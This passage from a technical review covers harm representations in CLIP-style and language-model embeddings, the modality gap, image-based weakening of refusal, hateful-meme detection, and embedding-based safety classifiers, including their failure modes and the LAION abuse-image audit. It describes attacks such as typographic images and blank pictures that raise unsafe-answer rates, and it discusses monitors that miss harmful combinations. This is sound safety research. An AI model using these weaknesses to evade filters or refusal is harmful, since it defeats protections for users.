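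Park and colleagues then deleted a pooled unsafe subspace and checked how many of each term's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The neighbours of unsafe terms changed most, followed by those of safety-adjacent terms and then those of general harmless terms. Deleting more directions increased the damage to safety-adjacent terms and began to affect general harmless terms too. The order was the same in T5 and in a larger CLIP-style text encoder that the generator SDXL uses. All of these are text encoders, so the result may not hold for image vectors. This result is why CALM corrects each prompt only for the categories of harm that the prompt resembles.

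### How harm can be separable without being compact

The detection rate of 94.5% is compatible with the low overlap between categories, because a linear classifier needs only one weighted sum that scores harmful terms higher than harmless ones. A compact subspace has to contain most of what those terms mean, which is a much stronger requirement.

A classifier's direction can detect several unrelated kinds of harm, yet deleting it can leave most of each harm in place, because the direction is a sum of unrelated parts. For example, four kinds of harm might share nothing, each lying along its own axis, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, with harmless terms near the origin. The direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives every harm a score of 0.5 and harmless terms a score near 0, so a cut-off of 0.25 separates them perfectly. But deleting that direction turns the first harm into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25,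 −0.25), which keeps 75% of its original squared length. With seven harms, 86% would remain.

The categories may also share a shift away from harmless content that the overlap test cannot detect. Suppose violent terms lie at (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), hateful ones at (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2), and all harmless terms have 0 as their first coordinate. The first coordinate then perfectly separates harmful terms from harmless ones. But the test subtracts each category's average, which is (1, 0, 0) for both, and this removes the difference. The remaining variation lies along the second axis for violence and the third for hate, so the overlap is 0. Park and colleagues' low scores therefore show that the categories vary internally in different ways, but don't rule out a shared shift.

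The classifier's success doesn't prove such a shift either. The seven unsafe and six general harmless lists contain 390 terms, and in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 390 points, however they are labelled. The terms held back from training do test whether the classifier can handle new words for familiar harms, but they don't test it on unfamiliar harms.

In *DTVI*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) assume that unsafe and harmless prompts are linearly separable in CLIP's text space, but their method keeps a separate direction for each harm.

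Generated images give some idea of how much different harms have in common. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) varied the harmful words that Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from and counted how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 still produced harmful images.

| Words to steer away from | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
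| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from the matching category worked best in both columns. For sexual prompts, the other categories barely helped, and steering away from hate increased the harm. Combining all categories lost most of the benefit, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to directions that partly cancel each other out. For violent prompts, every category reduced the harm, and steering away from illegal activity reduced it by almost two thirds. Violence may share more with other harms than sexual content does, but we would need a control that steers away from harmless words to tell how much of the reduction is specific to harm.

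### What different harms share in language models

Most of the evidence for a common harm direction comes from the hidden states of language models processing only text. This evidence often starts with a high detection rate, which can be misleading. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that were over 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets but often failed on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

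Much of the apparent region of harmful requests reflected how the requests were phrased. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless, but that rose to 83% to 100% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

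Training on more varied data gives better results. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on several sources of malicious prompts and tested them on a source left out of training. They measured AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5 9B. For Gemma 4 12B it was 0.74, but it rose to 0.93 when they added an instruction to classify the input.

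This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' findings than it appears to, even though both studies tested the same Llama model. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and counted errors at a fixed cut-off, whereas AUC measures only ranking. A probe can rank prompts well on a new dataset and still miss most of the harmful ones because its cut-off is too high for that dataset. David and Fomin also don't claim that their probes detect harm itself. In Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

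In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) report the most striking evidence for a single direction. They trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B for harms ranging from employment scams to racial hatred. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. But when they deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe, average accuracy only fell from 0.90 to 0.87, so plenty of information about harm lay in other directions.

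The experiment's design may also partly explain the common direction. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts all came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. If two harms differed from Alpaca by (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), their directions would have a cosine of 0.9, even though the parts specific to each harm are at right angles. If the shared 3 reflects how Alpaca's instructions are worded, the high cosine has little to do with harm. The probes' highest-scoring words suggest that something like this happened, since they included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman" for both weapons and data theft.

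A shared baseline also affects an analysis of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. In an exploratory post submitted to the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed a direction for each of seven harm categories in 39 snapshots. Each direction was the difference between the means for 1,000 harmful prompts and for safe prompts from Alpaca. The seven directions never merged. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs clustered fairly tightly, discrimination and hate speech lay further out, and privacy violations were the clearest outlier. Instruction training moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction but did not eliminate the separation. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the harms share a component but also differ persistently.

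Some of that structure comes from vocabulary. The same broad grouping was visible in the untrained network, which could not have represented what the words meant. Even there, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the AUC for early snapshots fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, the AUC on the rewritten prompts was high, so the finished model's directions must capture more than particular words.

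The finished model also appears to use a common component. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, exchanged parts of Olmo 3's hidden states between 42 pairs of matched requests. Exchanging a single harm direction affected refusals about as much as exchanging a larger subspace of moral content, while the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing with the size of the subspace. This suggests that refusal responds to roughly one of the directions that represent moral content, but it doesn't show that every harm lies along one line. About three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral subspace, and in Llama 3.1 refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

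Studies of refusal find a similar mixture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These kinds share a core of features, and each also has features of its own. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmful requests converge on one global direction, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary by task and occupy more dimensions. Deleting the global direction weakened the refusal of harmful requests more than it reduced mistaken refusals.

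Some categories of harmful content also cluster more tightly than others. *HarmProfile* (2026) maps harmful texts written by language models in two dimensions and shows tight clusters for hate, privacy and sexual content, while fraud and illicit activity are spread out and partly overlap. A single radius or cut-off is therefore unlikely to suit every category.

A detector can avoid the problem by modelling harmless content instead. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) use only harmless prompts to fit the radius of a region around a fixed centre. Their detector flags any prompt outside the region, so harmful prompts need not resemble one another. However, it relies on a text encoder that earlier safety training had taught to place harmless prompts close together and harmful ones further out. Ordinary CLIP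 has had no such training, so it may not group harmless prompts as varied as waterfalls and open-heart surgery.

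## When image and text vectors disagree, and when harm lies in their combination

A region fitted to harmless captions in CLIP's space would probably leave out most harmless photographs, because of the modality gap between image vectors and text vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the gap its name and measured it as the vector from the average caption to the average image:

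$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i$$

For 5,000 photographs and their captions, this vector had a length of 0.82, which is large in a space where every embedding has length 1. Models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences had gaps too.

The gap can distort a harmful direction. If the unsafe examples are mostly photographs and the safe ones mostly captions, the difference of means mainly points from text to images. Using captions for both groups avoids this because their shared offset cancels out. But a cut-off chosen on captions may still fail on photographs, because the gap shifts the average image's score along a direction w by w · Δ.

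### Why training does not close the gap

The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between similarities. Adding the same vector c to every caption changes image i's similarity to all of them by the same amount, $v_i\cdot c$, so the probability of picking the right caption stays the same. When matching captions to images, the change also roughly cancels if all images have about the same component along c. A constant offset therefore has almost no effect on the loss, apart from the effect of rescaling vectors to length 1.

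The two encoders have such an offset before training begins. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The cone's direction depends on the random starting weights, so two networks usually start with separate cones.

But the starting point explains only part of the gap. Liang and colleagues trained one model from an ordinary start and another after rotating its text vectors onto its image vectors. During training, the first model's gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30, and the second's from 0.04 to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap after removing the other suspected causes, and proposes calling it a "contrastive gap".

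The cleanest test uses only one modality. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two copies of one network the same starting weights and the same handwritten digits, with different random distortions. At a temperature of 0.01, where CLIP's training ends, the two sets of outputs were 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which copy a vector came from. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance.

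Mager and colleagues trace this to the way the loss treats mistakes at low temperatures. Write $a_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. If a wrong caption scores higher than the right one, the loss for that image is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

If the right caption scores 0.60 and the best wrong one scores 0.70, the loss at τ = 0.01 is 10. Halving all the differences between similarities reduces the loss to 5, although the wrong caption still scores higher. One way to shrink the differences is to give the image vectors and the text vectors each a large constant component, which leaves less of their fixed length for content. The loss formula doesn't require the two constant components to match. A simulation by Liang and colleagues is consistent with this account, because the pressure keeping image and text vectors apart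 disappeared when they removed the mismatched pairs.

Mager and colleagues reduce the gap by swapping some image and text vectors within each batch, so that some of the wrong pairings are between two images or two texts. A constant offset between image and text vectors then no longer cancels out. When they fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs, swapping 1% of the vectors reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12. The share of images for which the right caption ranked first stayed at 75.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.9% to 54.0%. Raising the temperature to 0.70 reduced the gap further, to 0.02, but caption accuracy fell to 49.7% and ImageNet accuracy to 15.5%.

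A smaller gap isn't always better. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that two attempts to narrow it after training sometimes made performance worse. When Liang and colleagues widened CLIP's gap from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP gave fewer offensive labels to photographs of people of every race in the test, with almost no loss of accuracy. On hateful memes, the best adjustment to the gap raised accuracy only from 58.00% to 58.11%, so the gap doesn't explain why that task is hard.

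### How an image can weaken refusal

Multimodal language models also have a modality gap, between their hidden states for text-only inputs and those for inputs with an image. This gap seems to affect whether they refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests paired with harmless pictures that are not needed to answer them. The table gives the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

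| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |

A blank picture weakened safety about as much as a real one, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues plotted the hidden state of the last input token along the two directions of greatest variation. They found that text-only inputs formed one cluster and inputs with pictures another, and they argue that safety training covered only the text-only cluster and doesn't carry over to the other. Re-centring the activations with neutral images, a method covered in the section on steering, sharply reduced the unsafe rate.

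Separate clusters are weak evidence on their own, because a picture adds 576 tokens to LLaVA's input and is likely to shift the hidden states anyway. The safety question is whether they shift along a direction that controls refusal.

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared how LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B represent requests with pictures and text-only versions of the same requests, in which a caption replaces the picture. Linear probes trained and tested on the text versions told safe requests from unsafe ones with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, while probes trained and tested on the picture versions reached only about 65%. When applied to the picture versions, the text probes classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

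Their correction, ShiftDC, separates the movement towards "safe" from the rest of what the picture adds. The safety direction s is a difference of means, from unsafe to safe, computed from text-only inputs. For a new input, the model first writes a caption. If $x_{\text{image}}$ and $x_{\text{caption}}$ are the hidden states with the picture and with the caption, ShiftDC computes

$$m=x_{\text{image}}-x_{\text{caption}},\qquad \hat{x}=x_{\text{image}}-\frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

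and passes on $\hat{x}$ to the later layers. Suppose s = (1, 0), the caption version of an unsafe request lies at (−1, 0), and the picture version lies at (0.5, 2). The picture has moved the state by (1.5, 2). ShiftDC removes the 1.5 and keeps the 2, which gives (−1, 2).

The corrected state always has the same component along s as the caption version ($\hat{x}\cdot s=x_{\text{caption}}\cdot s$). ShiftDC thus estimates safety from the caption and takes everything else from the picture. If the caption leaves out the dangerous detail, the correction can remove a warning that the picture had produced.

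Zou and colleagues tested five models on MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 prohibited scenarios. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Model | Text only | Generated picture | With ShiftDC | Picture of written words | With ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 30.1% | 60.5% | 32.1% |
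| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 40.5% | 72.0% | 43.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 74.4% | 45.4% |

ShiftDC helped in every case and hardly affected performance on ordinary visual tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, fell from 30.5 to 30.4. The share of harmless questions that the models misclassified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

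The same table gives reason to doubt that pictures in general make requests look safer. In three of the five models, a generated picture led to fewer harmful answers than text alone. Written words in a picture caused most of the increase. With ShiftDC, nearly every rate of harmful answers is below the text-only rate, so the method does more than restore the level of safety seen with text alone.

Zou and colleagues also report that the further a picture moves the state towards "safe", the more often the model answers. But this finding rests on four groups of inputs, two of which they sorted by whether the model answered. The cosine between the picture's shift and the safety direction was above 0.7 for the requests the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The hidden state of the last token may already reflect a decision to answer, so the high cosine could be a sign of that decision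 rather than its cause.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) offers another explanation, based on Qwen2-VL. In that model, signs of danger in the image tokens fail to reach the part of the space that the language model treats as unsafe, and they weaken from layer to layer. This could explain why models miss a request written inside a picture, but not Liu and colleagues' result with blank pictures, where all the danger was in the text. The two mechanisms may operate on different inputs.

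### Does a larger gap cause unsafe answers?

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between a model's image and text tokens by adding up, over all layers, how much they differ in average position and spread. Across five models, this gap correlated at 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers on HADES, a set of 750 harmful prompts with matching pictures. The gap after pretraining, when the model has learned to connect images to words but can't yet follow instructions, correlated at 0.78 with the finished model's unsafe rate.

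With only five models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, about 18% of the time. The models are also not independent, because two of them are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They differ in training data and methods too, and any of these differences could affect both the gap and safety.

An intervention is better evidence, and Yang and colleagues made one. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to pretraining for the average squared distance between the m image tokens and n text tokens of each pair:

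$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}+\frac{\alpha}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|f_a^{\text{image}}-f_b^{\text{text}}\|^2$$

The weight α keeps the penalty about as large as the ordinary captioning loss. The method uses no safety data. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe answers on HADES with real photographs fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. ShareGPT4V's average over seven tests fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's average over three tests fell from 54.4% to 30.1%.

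So changing the gap in training can change safety, but this doesn't show that the gap explains most of the problem. ReGap lowered LLaVA's average rate of unsafe answers over the seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%, only about 15% of the way to the 12.4% rate of its text-only language model. On FigStep, where the harmful request appears as writing in a picture, the rate barely moved, from 59.0% to 58.8%. The result also depends on where the penalty applies. Penalising the gap in the last layer instead of the input layer left the rate with real photographs at 63.5% and slightly raised it with generated images.

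The penalty may do more than reduce the gap. It pulls every image token towards every word of the caption, which could erase detail from the image. LLaVA's average score on ten ordinary benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, and its score for reading text in photographs fell from 58.2 to 55.6. Some of the gain in safety could come from the image influencing the model less, regardless of its distance from the text. Testing a penalty that erased as much detail without moving images closer to text would help to separate the two explanations.

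### Harm that neither part carries alone

In most of these tests, the request is harmful in itself, whether it appears as text or as writing in a picture. In memes, the harm can come from the combination of text and image. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today", which is kind by itself but mean over a photograph of a skunk. For each hateful meme in their dataset of 10,000 memes, annotators looked for a new image that would make it harmless, and for a new text that would do the same. In the skunk example, the new image could be of roses, and the new text could be a plain remark about how skunks smell. Kiela and colleagues call these harmless variants benign confounders.

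Confounders make up 40% of the test set. Another 40% are memes that are hateful only in combination, 10% contain a part that is hateful on its own, and 10% are random harmless memes. A detector that uses only the text will often receive the same sentence with both labels. The mixed pairs in ViSUv2 are easier in this respect because they join a safe part to one that is already harmful.

An obvious approach is to add the image vector v to the text vector t and train a linear classifier on the sum. But

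$$w\cdot(v+t)=w\cdot v+w\cdot t$$

so the image and the text each get a fixed score, whatever accompanies them. This is enough for the skunk: one point for a skunk, one for the compliment and a cut-off of 1.5 will do. It fails when the meaning of each part depends on the other, as in an extended version of another example from Kiela and colleagues.

| | "look how many people love you" | "look how many people hate you" |
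|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed in a desert | mean | harmless |
| Large crowd | harmless | mean |

Each image and each text appears once in a mean meme and once in a harmless one. The scores of the two mean memes therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the two harmless memes, so no cut-off can separate the mean memes from the harmless ones. Averaging the vectors, or placing them side by side before a linear classifier, has the same limitation.

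Multiplying an image score by a text score separates the mean memes from the harmless ones. If the crowd scores +1 and the tumbleweed −1, and "hate" scores +1 and "love" −1, the product is +1 for both mean memes and −1 for both harmless ones. Cosine similarity also sums products of image and text values, but it measures how well the two match. The text fits the image in one mean meme (the crowd with "hate") and contradicts it in the other (the tumbleweed with "love"), so similarity alone can't tell mean memes from harmless ones.

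Kiela and colleagues' baselines show the same limitation in practice. AUROC is another name for AUC, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 53.7 | 52.7% |
| Text only | 69.0 | 62.8% |
| Average of the image and text scores | 69.3 | 63.2% |
| Visual BERT, which processes image regions and words together | 75.4 | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | – | 84.7% |

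Adding the image by averaging improved on text alone by 0.3 points. A small non-linear network given both vectors did no better, with an AUROC of 67.8, although such a network can in principle compute products. It probably needed more examples, or more detail than the summary vectors contained. Letting image regions and words interact inside the model helped much more.

Scores soon rose, with Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020) reaching an AUROC of 80.5 and fourth place in the competition built on the dataset. Their system, described in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, combined several joint models and used extra copies of the contrasting examples. The competition used a separate test set, so this score isn't directly comparable with the baselines.

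CLIP provided stronger features, but Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* that the embedding space of CLIP-based detectors was not sensitive enough to the subtle differences that make a meme hateful. This is plausible because most of the wrong captions in a CLIP training batch describe entirely different scenes, so the encoder seldom has to distinguish captions that differ by one word.

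Mei and colleagues retrained the space with a contrastive loss guided by retrieved examples, so that its distances would reflect hatefulness. Their system reached an AUROC of 87.0, the best result on the dataset at the time and better than much larger multimodal models fine-tuned for the task. It can also classify a meme by looking up labelled examples, so a moderator can cover a new kind of hateful meme by adding examples, without retraining.

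Hateful memes keep changing as people fuse hateful images with other ideas or symbols. Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, used CLIP to trace this process. They found regular relationships between embeddings, both among images and between images and texts, similar to those in word vectors. Researchers can use this additive structure to search for variants of a known hateful meme, even though it fails to detect new hateful combinations.

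*Evolver* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the history of memes differently. It pairs a meme with related ones and prompts a large multimodal model to reason step by step about how the meme evolved, leaving the embedding space unchanged. This improved existing models' performance on three meme datasets.

### Where a model combines the parts

A multimodal language model can compute the interaction between image and text over many layers. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, looked for where the result appears. Their dataset, SSU-Bench, has 57 pairs that differ by one word or number in the prompt and 60 that differ in the image. For example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe with a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes it unsafe. Two annotators had to agree that each image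 and each prompt was harmless on its own.

Three models classified each combination as safe or unsafe, often incorrectly. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged both versions correctly in 43 of the 57 text pairs but only 25 of the 60 image pairs, and InternVL3-8B did so in only 15 of the image pairs.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues took pairs that a model got right and copied hidden states from the safe version into the unsafe one, one layer at a time. In early layers, copying the state of the changed word or image region moved the verdict towards "safe". In later layers, copying the state of the last input token worked instead. The switch came at about layer 45 of 64 in Qwen. In Gemma-3-12B, copying the last token's state in the image pairs recovered 39% of the difference in the verdict at one layer and 90% at the next.

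From that point on, a single direction, computed as a difference of means from the other pairs, changed the verdict about as well as the state copied from the matching example. This is compatible with the failure of added vectors on memes, because a linear method can't create the interaction between separate image and text vectors but can read the result once the model's layers have computed it.

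However, the direction predicts the model's answer better than it predicts the correct label. For image pairs, at the layer where copying began to work, it predicted each model's answer with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.995. Its AUC for the correct label was only 0.75 to 0.82, even in the last layer. A monitor built on this direction would therefore tend to miss the same dangerous combinations as the model.

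## Classifiers and monitors that read the embedding

Training an encoder such as CLIP takes far more compute than running it, so most classifiers that read its vectors keep its weights frozen, or unchanged. The encoder turns an image into a vector, a much smaller model turns the vector into a score, and the system flags the image if the score passes a cut-off. Developers need labelled examples of harm only to train the small model.

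One stored vector can also serve any number of classifiers. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that 32 graphics processors took a week to compute CLIP vectors for the dataset's more than five billion images. The vectors fill 9 terabytes, or about 1,500 bytes per image. Anyone who wants to check the dataset for a new kind of harm can run a small classifier over these vectors without downloading the images.

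### Learned captions and stored concepts

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduces Q16, a classifier named after a question in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or upset people. The method starts with two captions, "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative", and gives each image the label of the closer one. It then trains only the two caption vectors. Comparing an image with two captions amounts to scoring it along one direction, so Q16 is a linear probe without an offset. The probe starts from words, but the trained vectors no longer correspond to any sentence.

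The training images came from a set of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people rated from immoral to moral. Q16 reached 96.3% accuracy on images held back from training, and 60 training images were enough for more than 90%. Most of the relevant knowledge seems to come from CLIP's captioned training data. A standard image network reached 78–85% after pretraining on ImageNet, whose images have only category labels, but the same architecture reached 90.6% with CLIP's pretraining. These accuracy figures are inflated, however, because Schramowski and colleagues used only the 962 images rated clearly negative and the 712 rated clearly positive, and left out the 1,267 in between, which are probably the hardest to classify.

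When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, it flagged 40,501 images, about 3% of the total. The most common categories were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and hundreds of the images showed ticks and spiders. But Q16 also found swastikas, a bathtub stained with blood, and degrading pictures of women that an earlier search by hand had missed. The researchers therefore recommend having people review the flagged images rather than removing them automatically.

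The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion needs no training at all. It stores CLIP text vectors $c_k$ for 20 concepts such as "nude" and "porn", each with a preset cut-off $\tau_k$. It compares every generated picture with all of them and blacks out the picture if

$$\max_k\bigl(\cos(x,c_k)-\tau_k\bigr)>0$$

Suppose two concepts have cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.20, and a picture's similarities to them are 0.24 and 0.21. The checker blocks the picture because it exceeds the second cut-off, even though it is closer to the first concept. The checker blocks a cone around each concept, whereas Q16 blocks everything on one side of a flat boundary. Developers can block a new harm by adding one vector, but they still need examples to choose a sensible cut-off.

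LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, tagged sexual content with a small neural network that takes CLIP vectors as input. To train its classifiers, it collected 682,000 images, mostly by searching for pictures close in CLIP space to keywords for five categories, such as "neutral", "drawing" and "porn", so the labels partly reflect CLIP's own similarity scores. According to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), the CLIP-based classifier was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images. The paper also compared the classifier's scores with those of a hate-speech detector run on the captions, and found that filtering by the image score alone leaves hateful text in the dataset.

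All three classifiers inherit CLIP's associations, including unwanted ones. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) generated images to match prompts as closely as possible according to CLIP, and counted how many the Stable Diffusion checker flagged. The checker flagged images generated from some celebrity names, and the words closest to such images in CLIP's space included explicit ones. It flagged notably fewer images when they were generated using a CLIP model trained on LAION data. A filter that reads CLIP's vectors may therefore be stricter with some people's names or pictures than with others', depending on the encoder's training data.

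### Where the classifiers fail

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested these classifiers and several general-purpose multimodal language models on about 10,000 images from LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A dash in the table marks a category that a classifier does not cover.

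| Category | Q16 | LAION classifier | Stable Diffusion checker | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.65 | – | – | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | – | – | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.45 | – | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Hate | 0.53 | – | – | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The embedding classifiers do best on harms with a consistent look, such as nudity and gore. They do worse on hate and harassment, where a small symbol or some background knowledge can determine whether an image is harmful. The annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, which also limits how high any classifier can score.

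The style of an image also affects how accurately it is classified. The Stable Diffusion checker was made for generated images, yet it scored lower on them (0.73) than on photographs and other images from the web (0.83). Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed paintings and images arranged in a grid. To test this, they took 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised and made 153 variations with the same content, either more painterly or repeated in a grid. Accuracy generally fell as the painterly style grew stronger or the grid larger. A classifier trained on generated images, by contrast, did better on generated images than on real ones.

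A single vector for a whole image can also miss a small detail. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a classifier for sexual content that combines a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small scoring model. OpenAI first labelled each training image by whether its prompt looked unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images. It corrected the labels with a commercial image classifier, after checking 1,024 images by hand to choose the cut-off for that classifier's score.

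To teach the classifier to detect small details, OpenAI pasted sexual images onto many harmless ones, covering a fifth of each. It also pasted harmless images onto other harmless images in the same way, so that the classifier could not just learn to spot the pasting. In use, the classifier scores three overlapping crops of each image and keeps the highest score. The table shows how each change affected the classifier's results on unsafe images from early users and on 64 difficult images, most with small offensive areas, and its false alarms on a separate test set.

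| Version, each adding to the last | Early users' images caught | Difficult images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken from prompts | 73.5% | 1 of 64 | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 7 of 64 | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 89.8% | 24 of 64 | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 92.5% | 31 of 64 | 10.6% |
| Pasted images | 92.5% | 41 of 64 | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 93.9% | 50 of 64 | 10.4% |

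The encoder stayed frozen throughout and, until the last row, produced one vector per image, so the rise from 1 to 41 came entirely from making better use of the same vectors. CLIP's vectors already contained many of the small details, but the first scoring model had not learned to use them. The three crops helped differently, by giving the scoring model vectors of views in which the offensive area took up more of the picture.

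### Searching from known examples

A search can start from confirmed examples and look for their neighbours, instead of starting from words or trained weights. The best-known case is the Stanford Internet Observatory's audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). US law does not allow researchers to search for such images by viewing them, so the audit relied on software and on outside organisations permitted to view them.

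Thiel explained the steps in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He started with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection centre then checked the matches. For each confirmed match, Thiel used the dataset's own CLIP vectors to find the images closest in meaning and submitted those to PhotoDNA. He also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked its top results.

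MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for the first part of the dataset that Thiel searched. From 27 matches, the neighbour search produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, about one in 22, to known abuse images, and 43 of the 88 were distinct. The whole audit found at least 1,008 known abuse images. Even if the dataset contained a hundred times that many, they would make up only about one image in 58,000. Nearness in CLIP's space therefore narrowed the search greatly, but more than 95% of the neighbours still online were not known abuse images, so nearness alone could not establish what any of them showed.

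While building the dataset, LAION had tried to remove abuse images by comparing images with keywords, but this worked less well than searching for neighbours in the embedding. Thiel pointed out that one keyword, "underaged", is a legal concept that an image model has not really learned. He also said that fingerprint matching during collection would have removed every known abuse image. Fingerprint matching and neighbour search complement each other, because fingerprints recognise only images already in a database, while a neighbour search can also find new ones.

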